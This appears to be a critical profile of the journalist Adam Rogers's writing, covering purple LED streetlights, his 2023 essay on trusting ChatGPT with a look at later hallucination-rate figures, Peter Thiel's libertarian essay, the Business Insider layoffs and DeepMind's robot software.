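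White takes up three chapters, one of them on the Chicago World's Fair of 1893. Its main buildings were metal and glass sheds behind plaster fronts, which the architects designed to look like imperial Rome and painted white. Real Greek and Roman buildings had been brightly coloured. Rogers believes the architects knew this, because students at the Paris school where many of them had trained made colour paintings of the ruins. He sees the whiteness as a deliberate statement about who ran America, and the organisers put the colour and the foreign exhibits off to one side, on the Midway. The exception was Louis Sullivan's multicoloured Transportation Building, which Rogers told *99% Invisible* was the only one "that really had an influence". Sullivan would have disagreed, since he complained that the fair's classical style had set American architecture back half a century. Cities did go on building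 white columned museums and stations for decades.

The book received good reviews. Kirkus Reviews (2021) gave it a starred review and praised its "brio, dash, and crystal clearness", and the publisher's page for Rogers's *Full Spectrum* (2021) quotes *The Wall Street Journal* calling him "a seasoned raconteur". Kirkus's one apparent reservation was about his treatment of what colours mean to people and cultures, which it excused because scientists have barely begun to study the subject. Publishers Weekly found the book "breezy" and accessible, and picked out his account of Pointer's gamut, which it described as a map of every colour the eye can see. The gamut actually covers only the colours of real surfaces and excludes the more vivid colours that lights can produce.

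## Business Insider, chatbots and Scientific American

Insider hired Rogers as a senior tech correspondent after 18 years at *Wired*, so the move came in late 2021 or in 2022. The company was originally called Business Insider and returned to that name in late 2023. His beat was loosely defined, as it had been at *Wired*. Roush describes it as how technological and economic trends play out in daily life, with examples ranging from how America could build big infrastructure again to whether brain parasites influence start-up culture. Rogers also wrote about what powerful people in Silicon Valley believe.

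### The purple streetlights

From about 2020, some of the new white LED streetlights in North America turned purple. Vancouver had a few hundred of them. People called Duke Power, a utility in the Carolinas, to ask whether the color was for Halloween or the local football team. Others suspected 5G or government surveillance. Rogers looked into the purple lights for Insider in a story that Yield Pro reprinted as *The Great Purpling*.

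An LED chip emits a narrow band of wavelengths, so it can't make white light by itself. Manufacturers usually cover a blue chip with a yellow phosphor, a coating that absorbs part of the blue light and re-emits it at longer wavelengths. The eye sees the mixture of blue and yellow as white. A yellow photon carries less energy than the blue one it came from, and the difference turns into heat. For typical wavelengths of 450 and 560 nanometres, the loss is 1 − 450/560, or about 20%, so the phosphor produces its own heat while sitting on a warm chip.

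Vancouver and Duke Power told Rogers that the coating was coming away from the chips. He thought heat was the most likely cause, because it can curl the phosphor's edges and change its chemistry. Even a little peeling can noticeably change the balance of colors. As a hypothetical example, suppose an intact coating converts 80 of every 100 blue photons to yellow and lets 20 through. If it peels off a quarter of the chip, 25 photons escape directly, and the other 75 become 60 yellow and 15 blue. The lamp now emits 40 blue photons for every 60 yellow ones, nearly triple the original ratio of blue to yellow.

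Rogers is a little careless with the physics elsewhere in the piece. He says LEDs caught on partly because they don't get hot, then blames heat for ruining them. The chip does get hot, even though the beam is cool. He also says the purple lamps were objectively no less bright. That may be true of the power they radiate, but in daylight the eye is only about 4% as sensitive at 450 nanometres as at its peak, so a lamp that shifts towards blue loses much of its useful light.

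The reporting is better. Every affected city that answered Rogers, or had relevant public records, had bought its lights from Acuity Brands, which dominates the American market. Acuity admitted to "phosphor displacement" in a small percentage of fixtures from one of its sub-brands and was replacing them under warranty. It buys its LEDs from suppliers in Asia and would not discuss them, so Rogers could not establish who had made the faulty parts or what they had done wrong. Michael Pecht, an engineer at the University of Maryland who studies the reliability of electronics, told him that the chips are dependable and the packages around them cause the trouble. Pecht also said that companies that buy on price often don't know what they are buying.

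Rogers concluded that the lights were a "check-engine light on the entire infrastructure of modernity", and that if streetlights could break so oddly, so could everything else. The facts don't support so broad a conclusion. At Duke Power the fault affected about 1% of the LED lights, some 5,000, and the seller was paying to replace them. His point about concentration is stronger. One company supplies most of the lights, so the same fault turned up in Wisconsin, Florida and Vancouver. With a dozen suppliers, one bad batch would have been a local nuisance. Landymore retold the story for the website Futurism in *Defective LED Streetlights Are Turning the Night Purple* and suggested that cities might keep the colour.

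### Chatbots and suckers

In early February 2023, Google and Microsoft announced that they would add chatbots to their search engines. Within two weeks, Rogers published *ChatGPT is a robot con artist, and we're suckers for trusting it* (2023). Insider's business editor put the article at the top of the company's 19 February Sunday newsletter, headed *You're a sucker if you trust ChatGPT*.

The first half of his argument is about the machines. A chatbot runs on a large language model, an AI system trained on text to predict what comes next. Such a model in effect assigns a probability to a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

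P(sentence) = P(word 1) × P(word 2 | word 1) × P(word 3 | words 1 and 2) × …

The formula does not account for whether the sentence is true. Rogers took this point from researchers at DeepMind, Google's sister company, who had warned a year earlier that likely sentences are not reliably correct. He said more bluntly that the chatbots "are lying dumbasses". Google's advertisement for its chatbot, Bard, had already shown it getting an answer wrong, and Microsoft's public demonstration had failed basic fact checks.

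The second half is about people, and Rogers admits he is speculating, since nobody really knows why people believe things. He suggests several reasons why they would believe a machine they know to be unreliable. They have learned to trust search engines, so they are more inclined to trust an answer under Google's name. The answer is also written in fluent first-person prose, whereas a list of links would leave some of the judging to the reader. Explanations also feel good. The psychologist Alison Gopnik had proposed that people have one mental system for wondering and another for finding explanations, and that the pleasure of finding an explanation rewards the work of wondering. Rogers argues that a glib answer can give people the pleasure without the work. He worries most that people will be lazy, and won't care about errors they know about as long as the answers are right most of the time.

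He contrasts all this with the philosopher William Clifford, who argued in 1877 that people have a duty to earn their beliefs by patient investigation.

The argument about prediction is correct, but it doesn't fully support the insult. Likely sentences are often true because people usually get facts such as the capital of France right when they write about them. A model trained on their text should do well on widely covered facts and badly on obscure ones. Companies also train chatbots further after the prediction stage, and can reward them for declining to answer. The formula explains why chatbots give false answers, but not how often.

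"Lying" is also the wrong word if it implies an intention to deceive. Rogers's other phrase, "bullshit engines", is more accurate, because bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense is talk produced without regard to whether it is true. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) defended "lying" that April in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, arguing that warning the public mattered more than settling the terminology. That is a reasonable defence of using the word in a headline. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the company's newest model, GPT-4, as "still flawed, still limited", according to Fortune (2023).

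Rogers's case for human credulity is weaker. His main evidence is a Stanford study in which thousands of people read short persuasive articles on subjects such as carbon taxes, some written by people and some by GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. The two kinds changed readers' opinions about equally. Readers who preferred the machine's articles said they contained more evidence and better reasoning, while the human ones relied on anecdote. Rogers treats this as a sign of how easily people fall for chatbots, but sensible readers change their minds when an article seems better argued. That is a problem only if the evidence is invented, and he doesn't say whether it was. The study also fits poorly with his claim a few paragraphs earlier that chatbots persuade by sounding human, since here they persuade by sounding different from people.

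Clifford's standard is too strict to settle the matter either. Nobody can investigate every departure time and wiring diagram, and people who rely on a good source without checking it are not suckers. Whether it is foolish to trust a chatbot depends on how often it is wrong, how much is at stake and whether it gives any sign when it has no good answer.

In 2023 Rogers could only point to examples, but there are now measurements of the last of these. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions on a broad range of topics and calculates a hallucination rate. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, this is the share on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining:

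hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + refusals to answer)

In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, both newer OpenAI models.

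A rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of everything a model produces is false. Artificial Analysis also gives each model an overall score, which for the two Google models works out as the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. If the same holds for Claude Opus 5.5, the published figures imply roughly this:

| Model | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% | 50% |
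| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65% | 17% | 17% |

Claude Opus 5.5 gets more questions right than either Google model, but it also gives at least three times as many wrong answers. Someone who can check the answers might prefer it, while someone who can't would be safer with Argon.

Rogers wrote about "the chatbots" as if they were all alike, which was reasonable when the public had used only about three of them but doesn't work for 2026. His charge of "incontrovertible certainty" fits GPT-6.2 Astra fairly well on the questions it cannot answer correctly, but not Argon, which declines half the questions. "A complete lack of expertise" no longer describes GPT-6.2 Astra, which came second in Artificial Analysis's tests of factual knowledge and physics reasoning. Newer models do not always guess less, as the rate rose from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra and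 from Argon to Carbon. Rogers's practical advice to be wary of an easy answer has aged better than his description of chatbots.

### Altman, Thiel and techno-libertarianism

Rogers also read through Altman's many published writings for an article. Roush groups that article with Rogers's pieces on the politics and philosophy of Silicon Valley. Rogers's interest in Altman's writing doesn't imply a position on AI risk or regulation, and neither does the ChatGPT essay, which is about wrong answers and the people who believe them. The essay proposes no law, and the closest it comes to discussing whether AI might escape human control is a joke about the Terminator.

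Rogers was more openly political in 2025, when he tied the technology industry's rightward move to the thinking of Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and an early investor in Facebook. He argued that Thiel's short essay *The Education of a Libertarian* (2009) foreshadowed the programme of the second Trump administration. The essay appeared in Cato Unbound, an online journal of the libertarian Cato Institute. It is a well-known statement of techno-libertarianism, the view that technology entrepreneurs should shape the future with as little government as possible.

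The phrases Rogers quotes from Thiel are in Thiel's text. Thiel wrote that "the great task for libertarians" was to escape politics in all its forms. He said that the growth of welfare and the extension of the vote to women had made "capitalist democracy" an oxymoron, because welfare recipients and women were hard for libertarians to win over. He also credited companies like Facebook with new ways to form communities "not bounded by historical nation-states".

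Other passages support Rogers's case. Thiel wrote that he no longer believed "that freedom and democracy are compatible". He described PayPal's founding vision as a world currency free of government control, an idea that looks less eccentric given the Trump administration's support for cryptocurrency. He also thought the fate of the world might depend on a single person who builds "the machinery of freedom", a line that would understandably interest someone watching Elon Musk, another PayPal veteran, cut federal agencies in early 2025.

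Still, Thiel was recommending that libertarians escape politics. His three routes out were cyberspace, outer space and seasteading (founding settlements on the ocean). He called the attempt to educate the public politically a "fool's errand", and he did not propose that technology investors capture the government and run it. People who go into the White House have not escaped politics. Much of what the administration then did, including high tariffs and mass deportations, needed a stronger state, which a libertarian would ordinarily oppose.

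Thiel was replying to Patri Friedman, who ran a seasteading organisation and had argued a week earlier, in *Beyond Folk Activism* (2009), that libertarian advocacy was "an utter waste of time". The discussion was therefore about despair over politics, and some of Thiel's gloom is agreement with his host. He was also less optimistic than the phrase about Facebook suggests on its own. He added that an escape into virtual worlds might be "more imaginary than real", and he warned against technological utopianism, the belief that technology will bring freedom by itself.

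The remark about women drew so much anger that Thiel added a clarification. He wrote that it would be absurd to suggest taking women's votes away, and that he didn't think any class of people should lose the vote. Anyone who reads the essay as a plan to disenfranchise women has to account for this clarification. But he didn't take back the sentence about freedom and democracy, and he added that he had "little hope that voting will make things better".

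Rogers has found a good source for the impatience with voters and the faith in founders that many people saw in Washington in 2025, but the essay is a poor source for a programme. To show that it also shaped events, one would have to trace links through people and money. Such links exist, since Vice President JD Vance once worked for Thiel's investment firm and Thiel paid for much of the support behind Vance's 2022 Senate campaign. However, other technology leaders had their own reasons to move right, including antitrust cases and the previous administration's treatment of cryptocurrency, which did not depend on Thiel's writing.

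### The layoffs

Business Insider laid Rogers off on 29 May 2025, along with about a fifth of its staff. *Business Insider to cut 21% of staff* (Roush, 2025) reproduces the memo from the chief executive, Barbara Peng. Peng wrote that 70% of the business was sensitive to web traffic to some degree, and that the company had to be small enough to survive "extreme traffic drops outside of our control". The company would give up most of its shopping coverage, start a live-events business and scale back subjects that no longer drew enough readers.

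She also wrote that the company was "going all-in on AI". More than 70% of employees already used a corporate version of ChatGPT regularly, and the goal was 100%. Two years earlier, the company had run an essay calling people suckers for trusting ChatGPT.

Peng attributed the cuts to traffic and strategy and listed AI separately, as something the company would do next, so the irony is no evidence that AI took Rogers's job. She didn't explain individual cases. Rogers may have been vulnerable because his subjects included colour, parasites and city planning and the company was narrowing its coverage, although that is a guess. Press Gazette, a British trade publication, reported that many senior investigative journalists also lost their jobs, which suggested that saving money mattered as much as editorial priorities. The line about AI still worried staff. The newsroom and business together had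 employed about 1,000 people at the end of 2022 and looked likely to end up with around half that.

### Robots for Scientific American

Rogers has since written for Scientific American about SpaceX's exploding Starships, the turmoil in American science, delivery drones that lower packages into back gardens, and how to leave a message for future civilisations. In September 2026 he returned to AI with *Google DeepMind wants to build an AI brain that can jump between robot bodies*, an article about the Gemini Robotics 2 software.

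Older industrial robots repeat motions that engineers have specified in advance, sometimes to the millimetre. That works on a car assembly line, where every part is in its place, but fails in a kitchen. Google DeepMind, which Google formed in 2023 by merging DeepMind with another of its AI teams, wants robots to learn instead. One method is reinforcement learning, in which a system repeatedly tries a task, in the real world or a simulation, and adjusts according to how well it does. DeepMind used this method in AlphaGo, the program that made it famous by beating one of the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016. Google DeepMind also hopes that a skill learned in one job, or in one robot's body, will carry over to another, much as a language model can apply what it has learned from one kind of text to a different task.

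Antipov (2026) explains in *DeepMind хочет создать один «мозг», который можно пересаживать между роботами*, on the Russian site SecurityLab, that the system has three parts. The main model turns camera images and a spoken or written command into movements. A second model plans jobs with many steps and checks progress. A third runs on the robot, and engineers can usually adapt it to a new two-armed machine with fewer than 200 examples and a few hours of extra training. "One brain" is therefore a simplification, though the same version of the main model runs both a humanoid, Apptronik's Apollo 2, and a two-armed research platform.

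Rogers's best explanation comes from Kanishka Rao, an engineer at DeepMind, who compares backflips with scrambled eggs. A robot doing a backflip has to deal mainly with its own body, which its builders know exactly. To cook eggs, it has to handle things it has never touched, each of which gives, slips or breaks differently. Rogers also reports that this is harder because developers have enormous numbers of training images but no comparable data on touch, force and joint position, so a robot can see a grape clearly and still squash it.

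His tone towards the company is much warmer than in 2023, when Google was one of his two main targets. He opens with Rao's childhood affection for the robots in *Star Wars* and *The Jetsons*, lets DeepMind's staff explain much of the work, and jokes that the machines are "starting to act like robot servants". This is partly because one piece is an opinion essay and the other a report from a laboratory. He reserves his scepticism for the investors. Morgan Stanley has projected a market for humanoid robots of more than $5 trillion by 2050, and Rogers observes that all this money depends on machines "that still struggle with everyday chores".

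Rogers is generous, though, in writing that the software lets robots change lightbulbs. In DeepMind's tests, according to Antipov, Apollo 2 unscrewed a bulb in 92% of attempts but installed one in only 36%. If the two steps are independent, it would complete the whole job about one time in three (0.92 × 0.36 = 0.33). It picked objects off a shelf in 76% of trials but off the floor in only 46%, and used a dustpan successfully in 32%. The two-armed platform, which has simple grippers instead of Apollo 2's fingers, fitted parts together in about 90% of attempts. Google DeepMind (2026) acknowledged that its robots still need to move faster, and Rao called true dexterity a distant goal, as reported in The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. He said that people adjust after a mistake or two, while robots need far more practice.
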